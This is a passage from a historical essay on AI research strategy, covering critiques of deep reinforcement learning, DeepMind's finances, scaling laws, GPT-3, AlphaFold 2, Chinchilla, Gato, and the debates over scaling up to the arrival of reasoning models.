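| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

These average scores per game are weaker evidence against A3C than they appear. Kansky and colleagues did not report how well A3C played the unchanged game, so nobody can tell how much of its poor score came from the change and how much from poor learning beforehand. They trained it for 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each Atari game. Its scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 around an average of 0.60 for the raised paddle.

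A further test is more convincing because both methods trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of six colours each earned a point, bricks of two other colours each lost a point, and the colours appeared in random places. Kansky and colleagues then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.77. A3C did not favour either side and averaged 1.55 with labels and −3.80 without them.

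A3C had apparently learned what to do in familiar layouts without learning which colours earned points. As Irpan noted, some of this brittleness comes from the training, since an agent that sees only one layout earns no reward for handling others. DeepMind had found that simulated figures learned to run more robustly when they trained on varied terrain. Varied training widens the range of conditions an agent can handle, but people still have to think of the variations.

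### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus (2018) drew on these findings in *Deep Learning* to argue more broadly that neural networks would need to be combined with other methods to reach AGI. He listed ten limits of deep learning. It needs too much data and transfers poorly to new situations. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a clause, and it does poorly at inferences that a text leaves unstated. It is opaque, it makes little use of what people already know (Newton's laws, for instance), and it can't by itself tell causes from correlations. It depends on the world staying stable. Its answers can't be fully trusted, because small changes to the input can make them wrong. Engineers also find it hard to build on, because they can't guarantee how it will behave in new conditions.

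Marcus traced many of these problems to one underlying weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones, returning 14 for 15. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never seen an example where the last digit should be 1. He concluded that networks can fill in gaps among their examples but cannot extend a rule beyond them.

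The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the training examples fit both "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it with 0". A person picks the simpler rule because they know what people usually mean. The networks lacked that prior knowledge, which was also the issue in the dispute over Frostbite.

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic methods, which handle abstract rules well, and to borrow more from the psychology of how children learn. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens his survey to the one the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made during the first round of arguments about AI. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, quoting a news report from December 2018, says that even DeepMind's Hassabis did not expect deep neural networks to lead to superintelligent robots.

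Some items on the list have held up better than others. Marcus thought that some questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, lay outside the scope of deep learning, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had tried to answer such questions with it. Language models now answer them routinely, but the models are still opaque and people can still fool them.

### The *Wired* essay

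DeepMind's accounts for 2018 became public in August 2019, and Marcus used them to raise the question of its research strategy in a *Wired* essay, *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. DeepMind had lost $154 million in 2016, $341 million in 2017 and $572 million in 2018, more than $1 billion in total. The essay makes a financial argument and a technical one.

The financial argument is that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was spending heavily for a small direct return. DeepMind's revenue for 2018 was about $125 million. *Deep Mind's Business Model* quotes a *Forbes* article that blamed the growing losses on hiring hundreds of expensive researchers without significant revenue to match. Marcus compared the sum with the Large Hadron Collider, which costs around $1 billion a year, and thought that true general intelligence would be worth far more. He was more worried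 that disappointed investors might turn against the whole field.

The technical argument is that DeepMind relied too heavily on deep reinforcement learning, and that the method works only in narrow and stable conditions. Marcus cited the raised paddle in Breakout and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which had beaten professionals on one map with one of the game's three races. The method needed millions of practice games, and few problems outside games are as stable as Go, whose rules had stayed the same for two thousand years. He predicted that in ten years people would think deep reinforcement learning had been overrated in the late 2010s and that the field had neglected other important research.

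The argument about DeepMind's losses and the argument about its method need different evidence. A laboratory that employs hundreds of researchers and sells little will lose about as much money whether its method is right or wrong, and a profit would not have improved DQN's performance on Frostbite. Marcus connected the two arguments through opportunity cost, since money spent on reinforcement learning is unavailable for ideas from the study of human cognition. That is a fair way to judge a research strategy, but it also requires evidence about the alternative. Marcus had plenty of evidence that deep reinforcement learning was limited and much less that cognitively inspired systems would do better at scale. Schema Networks had beaten deep reinforcement learning on a simplified Breakout, but nobody had shown that they could learn dozens of different games from the screen.

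He also overstated how much DeepMind depended on reinforcement learning. The company had built WaveNet, which generates speech, and the first version of AlphaFold, and neither relied on it.

### Research spending and the later accounts

Many people replied that the losses were a normal cost of research. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, an account from the time by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that technology companies do well to invest in technologies that might otherwise disrupt them. It quotes one commentator who thought deep reinforcement learning was brittle but the spending was sensible, because DeepMind cost Alphabet about 1 per cent of its profit and brought in talent and publicity. Alphabet made about $31 billion in 2018, so the true share was nearer 2 per cent, but the company could still afford to fund research that was unlikely to succeed.

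*Deep Mind's Business Model*, a short poem on a New York University website, predicts in its closing couplet that DeepMind's funding will probably "run dry" before the company builds a general AI.

DeepMind's accounts show that its annual loss barely grew in 2019, from £470 million to £477 million. Alphabet also wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. In 2020 DeepMind's revenue tripled to £826 million, and it reported its first profit, of £44 million.

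The profit did not prove Marcus wrong about the research. DeepMind earned its revenue by selling services to other Alphabet companies, and Alphabet could set the prices. The profit is therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind's work was worth to anyone outside Alphabet, though it does show that Alphabet was willing to keep paying. Marcus's essay had warned that Alphabet or investors would lose patience, and that did not happen.

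### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019, five months before the *Wired* essay, Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that is the best-known defence of the opposite research philosophy. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, then worked at both the University of Alberta and DeepMind. He argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

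Sutton described a recurring pattern in which researchers build what they know into a program, which helps immediately and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and someone else does better with a simpler method and far more computation. In chess, massive search beat programs that tried to capture how masters think, and the same happened later in Go, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning displaced programs built on knowledge of vocal tracts or of edges and shapes. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, while researchers' understanding of the problem grows far more slowly. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, and he wanted researchers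 to build in only the means of discovering knowledge.

If Sutton is right, much of what Marcus recommended would help for a few years and then hinder progress. Cyc fits this prediction well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who founded a company with Marcus in 2019, replied to Sutton within a week. He pointed out that successful image recognition relies on convolution, a network design with the built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks argued that people were still contributing knowledge, but through the design of the network. He also doubted that computing would go on getting cheaper at the old rate. Marcus had made a related point in 2018 about AlphaZero, whose designers gave it a sophisticated method of search. Since Sutton counts search as a general method, that example does little to weaken his argument, but convolution is an exception to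 the strict version of his rule.

Sutton's examples are also all successes. The Fifth Generation project put a great deal of computing power behind a general method, logical inference, and still failed. So his lesson is a reason to prefer methods that improve with computation, but it doesn't help predict which of them will keep improving.

*The Bitter Lesson* is a weak defence of DeepMind's approach. Sutton argued for general methods that use a lot of computation, but these include training a network to predict text as well as learning from a game score. He could be right about hand-built knowledge even if DeepMind was wrong to concentrate on agents that learned each game from scratch.

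Marcus's ten-year forecast runs until 2029. Few people now expect an agent that learns games from scratch to develop into AGI, and to that extent he was right. But reinforcement learning has since become a central part of training language models, which have already learned a great deal from text. Irpan listed a similar approach among possible solutions in 2018. He noted that the original AlphaGo first learned from human games, then used reinforcement learning to improve on them, and called that a good recipe.

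## How OpenAI and DeepMind answered, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning almost as heavily as DeepMind did, and critics could make the same complaints about its results. That April its program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself. In October OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, although a conventional program chose the moves. Over the next few years OpenAI put most of its people and computing power into language models, while DeepMind kept working on reinforcement learning and added several other lines of research.

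### OpenAI narrows its research

OpenAI did not begin with a plan to build language models. In *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast interview, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who ran the robotics team, said the company started all sorts of projects in its early days without a clear idea of what it wanted to build. Its work on the video game Dota pushed it towards using more computing power. In a passage that the writer gwern transcribed, Zaremba recalled people saying that the reinforcement learning of the day had no chance at the game. He said the team looked at several alternatives, then was surprised to find that existing methods worked extremely well with enough computing power.

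Staff who worked on safety also pushed for larger models. According to Zaremba, they were trying to predict what resources AGI would need, and noticed how much models improved as they grew. Text suited this approach because the web has so much of it and every next word serves as a training example. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020, and the public learned of it the following July from Zaremba's interview. He had once expected robots to get very far with reinforcement learning and data they generated themselves. By 2021 he thought that pretraining made a given gain in intelligence about 100 times cheaper (an offhand estimate), and robots had nothing like the web to pretrain on. Video might fill the gap one day, but video models needed far more computing power than text models, and a robot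 would have to run them in real time. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to a field with several. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), that reinforcement learning with human feedback was giving faster progress.

Zaremba still believed in the robotics team's approach, and thought OpenAI would have continued it if it had been a robotics company. He closed the team because he no longer saw robotics as a fast route to AGI. Oitzman (2021) doubted that text was a better route, writing in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, on a robotics trade site, that AI could not yet write the marketing copy on an Amazon product page and was decades away from general intelligence.

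### A formula for the gains from size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave OpenAI a way to forecast what a larger model would achieve. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, meaning its average prediction error on text it had not seen. With plenty of data and training time, the loss *L* followed a simple formula in the number of parameters *N*:

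*L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076*

The large constant depends on how engineers split text into tokens. The exponent, 0.076, sets how fast the loss falls. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 16 per cent (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84), and twice as many lower it by 5 per cent. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, it converts into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token.

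| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. The network's shape hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly.

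An optimist could point out that these trends held over more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending. A laboratory could therefore estimate a larger model's loss before paying for it, which is rare in research. A sceptic could cite the same curve, because the first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.38 and the next by only 0.32. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Kaplan and colleagues wrote both that returns to scale were diminishing and that larger models would probably continue to perform better.

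The disagreement is about how much more capable a model becomes as its loss falls, and the formula has no term for capability. Suppose a text reads "48 plus 76 is". A model that has learned only grammar will predict some number, while one that has also learned to add will predict 124. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so learning to add barely changes the average loss, and a small improvement in loss could reflect an important new skill. But a model could also lower its loss by memorising more football scores. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether improvements in loss would carry over to useful tasks.

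They also expected the trend to fail eventually. They recommended spending most extra computing power on larger models and little on more text, so at some point there would be too little text to reach the loss that the formula for computing power predicts. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that either number could be wrong by a factor of ten. They raised the possibility that a model would by then have learned everything that text can reliably teach it.

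### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the forecast within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend.

GPT-3 could also perform a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training. If a user types "bread, pain; cheese, fromage; milk," the model continues with "lait", because a French translation is the most likely next word. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it answered 64.3 per cent correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0 per cent after one example and 71.2 per cent after several. The last score matched or beat those of systems trained specifically for that test. DeepMind's DQN had needed a new network for each Atari game, so this was a large step towards generality.

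GPT-3 did not settle the older complaint about sample efficiency, since it was trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Brown and colleagues also could not tell whether it learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks from its training. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

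They wrote in their paper that OpenAI's own strategy of scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits, because the training treats every word as equally important, gives the model no goals and never shows it the physical world. They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images.

OpenAI followed the first two suggestions. In a method it published in early 2022, people write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of the model's answers to the same request. Engineers train a second network to predict the rankings and use its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's testers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. So although OpenAI had concentrated on one kind of system, it was still willing to change how it trained it.

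### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's greatest success of the period was in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that had little to do with language or games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict it from the sequence of amino acids.

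They also had an unusually good test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given competing teams only the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published, so the teams cannot look up the answers. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70 per cent are within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2 and all within 4, the score is (70 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4, or 90. A score of about 20 is roughly random, and one of about 50 means the overall shape is right.

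DeepMind's first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018, though it gave the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that a redesigned version had a median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who served on the assessment team, considered this comparable to experimental results. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions scored below 60. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives its median error along the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

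The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray measurements of a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so there was no known answer to copy. They solved it readily when they used AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point.

AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins. If two amino acids tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network estimates where the amino acids in each pair sit relative to each other. It checks these estimates in groups of three amino acids, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. It then treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, moves the pieces into position, and feeds the result back through the network to refine it.

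Jumper and colleagues built a lot of knowledge about biology and geometry into AlphaFold 2, which fits poorly with a strict reading of "The Bitter Lesson". They trained the network on known protein structures instead of using reinforcement learning. Its design supports Marcus's view that built-in knowledge can help.

DeepMind later predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins and released them for free. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the project, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the biochemist David Baker. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's static shape, but not how the protein moves or changes when it interacts with other molecules. It also could not do anything outside biology, so it was only indirect progress towards AGI.

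Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes how Hassabis decided whether to persist with a project like this. His first company, a games studio, had spent years on an impossible design because its engineers did not want to tell him it was impossible. At DeepMind he instead looked at whether a team was still producing ideas, even wrong ones, and took silence as a sign that it was stuck. Mallaby says this test was important to AlphaFold's success. The test is informal, and Cyc's builders might well have passed it, but it gave Hassabis information that a progress report would not.

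### "Reward is Enough"

Others at DeepMind stayed with reinforcement learning. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and his co-authors Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels. On this view, researchers do not need separate theories of perception, memory and social skill, because a powerful enough learner would acquire all three by maximising a single reward.

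The argument is more persuasive about what is possible than about what a laboratory should fund. Evolution produced human intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction, but it took billions of years. Silver and his co-authors gave no guarantee about how much experience an artificial learner would need, and Irpan's main objection had been the amount required. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number also represents conflicting goals, such as speed and safety, poorly. Meanwhile, GPT-3 had acquired many abilities by predicting text, without any reward from an environment.

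### Chinchilla

DeepMind also built large language models. By December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, it had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, though it waited a year to publish the results. It then found that the field, including its own team, had been scaling such models inefficiently.

Because training computation grows with both parameters and text, a laboratory with a fixed computing budget has to halve the text if it doubles the size of its model. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a laboratory with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. One reason was that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls greater sample efficiency. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud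 and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for a tenfold increase in computation.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to the training schedule. Engineers adjust a network in smaller and smaller steps as training nears its end, and these last steps improve it noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models and taken results partway through, before the final steps. This understated how well short training runs could do and distorted the comparison between size and data. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

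Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher.

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Score on exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's exam score already exceeded the 63.4 per cent that a panel of forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023. Chinchilla also took less computing power to run than Gopher, because it was a quarter of the size.

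Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss shows where the gain came from:

*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. With the fitted values, Gopher's penalties were 0.052 for size and 0.251 for text, about 0.30 in total. Chinchilla's size penalty was slightly higher, at 0.083, but its text penalty was much lower, at 0.163, for a total of about 0.25. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the formula had been fitted incorrectly, but their corrected version supported the same rule of equal growth.

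Chinchilla helped both sides of the argument about scaling. It showed that laboratories could build much better models without more computing power, but it also made data a more serious constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times the computation used to train Gopher.

### Gato and the claim that only scale remained

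Two months later DeepMind tried training agents the way language models are trained. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The researchers turned words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into one long sequence of tokens, and trained the network to predict the next word or action. For the control tasks, it mostly imitated recordings of specialist agents, many of them trained with reinforcement learning.

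Gato trained on 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it scored at least half as well as the specialist it had imitated. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. The same kind of network, trained on Atari alone, beat the human average on 44, so generality reduced performance at this size. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and found that larger versions did better than smaller ones.

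Skill at hundreds of familiar tasks is weaker evidence of generality than quick learning of an unfamiliar one. Reed and colleagues tested how quickly Gato learned by holding back four tasks from its training and then giving it a limited number of demonstrations of each. Training on everything else helped most in two simulated control tasks. In a navigation task, training on similar environments alone was enough. In the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from scratch did better than one with the earlier training. In its training with a robot arm, Gato had only seen red blocks go on blue ones, but after 500 demonstrations it put blue on green 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network without the earlier training. It still had to be retrained for each new task because demonstrations took up too many tokens to fit in its input, whereas GPT-3 could often pick up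 a new text task from the input alone.

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, drew a much bolder conclusion. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote on Twitter in May 2022, as The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports. His full message was less extreme, listing work still to do on efficiency, memory, new kinds of data and safety. In a follow-up he called for research on these problems and, replying to critics such as Marcus, dismissed philosophical argument about symbols.

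A writer for The Next Web objected that Gato was only a bundle of narrow models. Gato used one set of parameters for every task, so the objection was wrong about the design, but the results on new tasks gave the complaint some support. According to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, LeCun thought that some fundamental concepts were still missing and that nobody yet knew what they were. Marcus criticized the reliance on scale, which he called "scaling-über-alles", and argued that steady improvement on some measures does not show that a method will reach general intelligence. He was still criticizing it three years later in Fortune (2025), where he estimated that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the premise.

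De Freitas was right that much progress would come from larger models. But Gato was weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Chinchilla had just shown that "scale" left important decisions open, such as how much data to train on. A laboratory that followed the 2020 advice and simply enlarged its models in 2022 would have wasted much of its computing power.

### Small teams and large ones

DeepMind had the language models, computing power and researchers to compete with OpenAI, but it organised its work differently. *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams* (2026), a newsletter article by a former Google employee who owns Google shares, quotes an anonymous former DeepMind researcher on the difference. DeepMind hired mainly from universities, and its researchers wanted to be first or last author on their papers. Because only two people can hold those places, they tended to form teams of two or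 three and pursue speculative ideas. OpenAI had tried to copy this approach, but by his account its star researchers soon left. It then hired more engineers without academic records, gave scientists and engineers the same job title, and asked them to work on one large system.

His account is too simple, because DeepMind could certainly assemble a large team when it had a clear target. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, and the GPT-3 paper has 31. But he was describing what people had an incentive to do when nobody had set such a target, and the difference matters in that case. A language model depends on people who clean data, keep thousands of chips running and repair training runs that go wrong. This work rarely leads to a famous paper, yet a failure in any part of it can spoil the model.

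Small teams suit research in which nobody knows which idea will work. If 20 teams each try something different and 19 fail, the laboratory still has a success. Splitting resources this way is wasteful once everyone agrees on the idea and the remaining task is to scale it up. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula for computing power, if a laboratory splits its budget equally among 20 language models, each has a loss about 16 per cent higher than a single model trained with the whole budget.

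### ChatGPT and the merger

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a later version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to hold a conversation. It gained a million users in five days.

Google had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and an improved version in May 2022. According to the newsletter article, LaMDA's first product manager said that executives worried about embarrassing or dangerous answers, held the system to the standards of Google's search engine, and doubted that people would want a chatbot that often made things up. These worries were reasonable because Google's main business depended on people trusting its answers, while OpenAI had much less to lose. Google's delay therefore came partly from business caution, not from misjudging the technology.

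After ChatGPT's success, Google declared an internal emergency, and in March 2023 it released a chatbot called Bard. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, which Hassabis led.

The two laboratories had been duplicating each other's most expensive work. Google Brain published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, within days of the Chinchilla paper. It had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, but by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model of nearly that size needed about 11 trillion. Google Brain had spent a very large budget in a way that its sister laboratory had just found inefficient. As long as each laboratory trained its own models, neither could use all of Google's chips or experts.

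The merger gave Google a single effort, Gemini, and Google released the first version that December. Its technical report listed more than 900 authors. The newsletter article quotes a former senior engineer saying that a sense of purpose had returned, and describes staff working across eight time zones. Google could also get Gemini to users quickly, and Gemini features eventually reached all seven of its services with more than 2 billion monthly users. By November 2025, Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models, and OpenAI declared an emergency of its own. Google fell behind again in 2026, especially in coding, which contributed to another reorganisation.

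Google gave up a good deal of freedom when it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Researchers at Google Brain had chosen much of their own work, and in 2017 they had used that freedom to develop the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and Gato. DeepMind lost some of its distance from Google's products, after years of asking for more independence without getting it. When the two laboratories were separate, with different leaders and tastes, an idea that one rejected might survive at the other. After the merger, a misjudgement by one group of leaders could affect nearly all of Google's AI research.

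### Two bets and their results

In a February 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Hassabis explained why he had not concentrated on language models sooner. He called them almost unreasonably effective, and said that five years earlier he would have expected them to need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to how the brain works. If he thought several inventions were missing, he had good reason to pursue several lines of research. Mallaby, however, thinks Hassabis was too slow to recognise the importance of transformers.

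The criticism is fairer for 2021 than for 2019. When OpenAI began to narrow its research, Kaplan and colleagues had not yet published their formulas, and nobody had built anything like GPT-3. By the middle of 2020 the Kaplan and GPT-3 papers were both public, and the evidence for a larger bet on text was strong. DeepMind responded by building Gopher, but it did not make language models the centre of the laboratory or release one to the public. Hassabis's view has since moved a long way. In Hassabis and Manyika, he has no doubt that such models will form the backbone of any future AGI, even if they may not be enough on their own.

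OpenAI released a successful product first because it concentrated its research. ChatGPT gave it users, revenue and a lead that Google needed about three years to overcome. DeepMind's diversification produced AlphaFold, which biologists worldwide now use and which work on chatbots in those years would not have produced. A popular product and 200 million protein structures can't be compared on a common scale, so which one a laboratory prefers depends on its goal.

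The comparison also makes OpenAI's strategy look better than it was. OpenAI was able to concentrate partly because other laboratories had explored and published. The transformer came from Google, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, had jointly developed an early version of learning from human feedback in 2017. If every laboratory had concentrated as early as OpenAI did, there might have been fewer promising ideas to concentrate on.

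OpenAI also took a bigger risk than DeepMind. If the scaling trend had broken down soon after GPT-3, OpenAI would have had little else to fall back on, whereas DeepMind would still have had AlphaFold.

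## Doubts about scaling language models, 2022 to 2026

The scaling trend did not break down after GPT-3, but from 2022 to 2025 people kept reporting that it had, or soon would. Some of them had noticed a real slowdown in pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining improved very little between early 2023 and late 2025, according to figures it published in November 2026. Its models still became far more capable in those years because OpenAI and its competitors had found a second way to improve them. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again.

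### Marcus's wall

In March 2022, two months before Gato, Marcus attacked scaling in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He objected that Kaplan and colleagues' formulas track how well a model predicts words, which he thought was quite different from understanding them. He also argued that the formulas are just observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, so they might stop holding. He suspected this had already begun, because larger models from DeepMind and Google were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

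Marcus used GPT-3's mistakes as evidence. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. It continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus also cited NetHack, an old computer game that generates a new dungeon each time someone plays. In a 2021 NetHack contest, a purely symbolic program beat the best neural network entries by three to one. As in 2018, he concluded that the field needed hybrids of the two approaches.

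The examples were soon out of date. GPT-4 came out a year later and scored 86.4 per cent on exam questions in 57 subjects, up from Chinchilla's 67.6 per cent, and current models have no trouble with the juice example. The objections have lasted longer, since researchers still argue about how much they can infer about ability from a lower loss, and OpenAI's pretraining trend did flatten about a year after the essay.

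Marcus has since described the essay as narrower than it was. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he calls it an essay about the limits of pure scaling. Those descriptions are fair to his argument about the formulas. But he also wrote in 2022 that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs, and the results since then make that claim hard to defend.

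### The disappointing models of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

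Sutskever gave his reasons at a conference in December, saying that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared text to a fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had already expected a shortage of text, so the argument wasn't new, but it carried more weight coming from someone who had helped build OpenAI's strategy on scale.

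OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computation to pretrain than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier GPT models had each taken roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lack of much larger models to a shortage of chips at OpenAI, although the obvious conclusion was that larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Newer chips were about three times as fast, so a run 100 times as large would have needed some 800,000 of them for a similar period. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve its users.

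If nobody trained the much larger model, then its failure was never shown. The closest test was GPT-4.5, and its loss did fall, as later figures show.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said he thought the field was returning to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, because they generalise far worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who spends 10,000 hours practising for programming contests, and asked whether that student would have a better career than one who did well after 100 hours. He doubted the method rather than AGI itself, and still expected machines that learn as well as people within 5 to 20 years.

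### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared the doubt. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society, published a report with a survey of 475 people. About 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

This figure, which critics of the laboratories often cite, is weaker support for a change of strategy than it looks. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and few academics can see what the laboratories are testing internally. A bigger problem is that the wording left "current approach" open to interpretation. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and a respondent who thought that a language model with much more reinforcement learning would be enough could reasonably have counted that as either a current approach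 or a new one.

Even a clear answer of "unlikely" is compatible with what the laboratories were doing. Hassabis ran a laboratory with language models at its centre, yet he might have given the same answer as the majority, because he suspected that one or two breakthroughs were missing. The survey measured whether researchers thought scaling was sufficient, but a director also needs to know whether something else would work better.

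### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI had announced its answer, o1, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. o1 was a reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described its own. DeepSeek made the simplest version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it any worked solutions.

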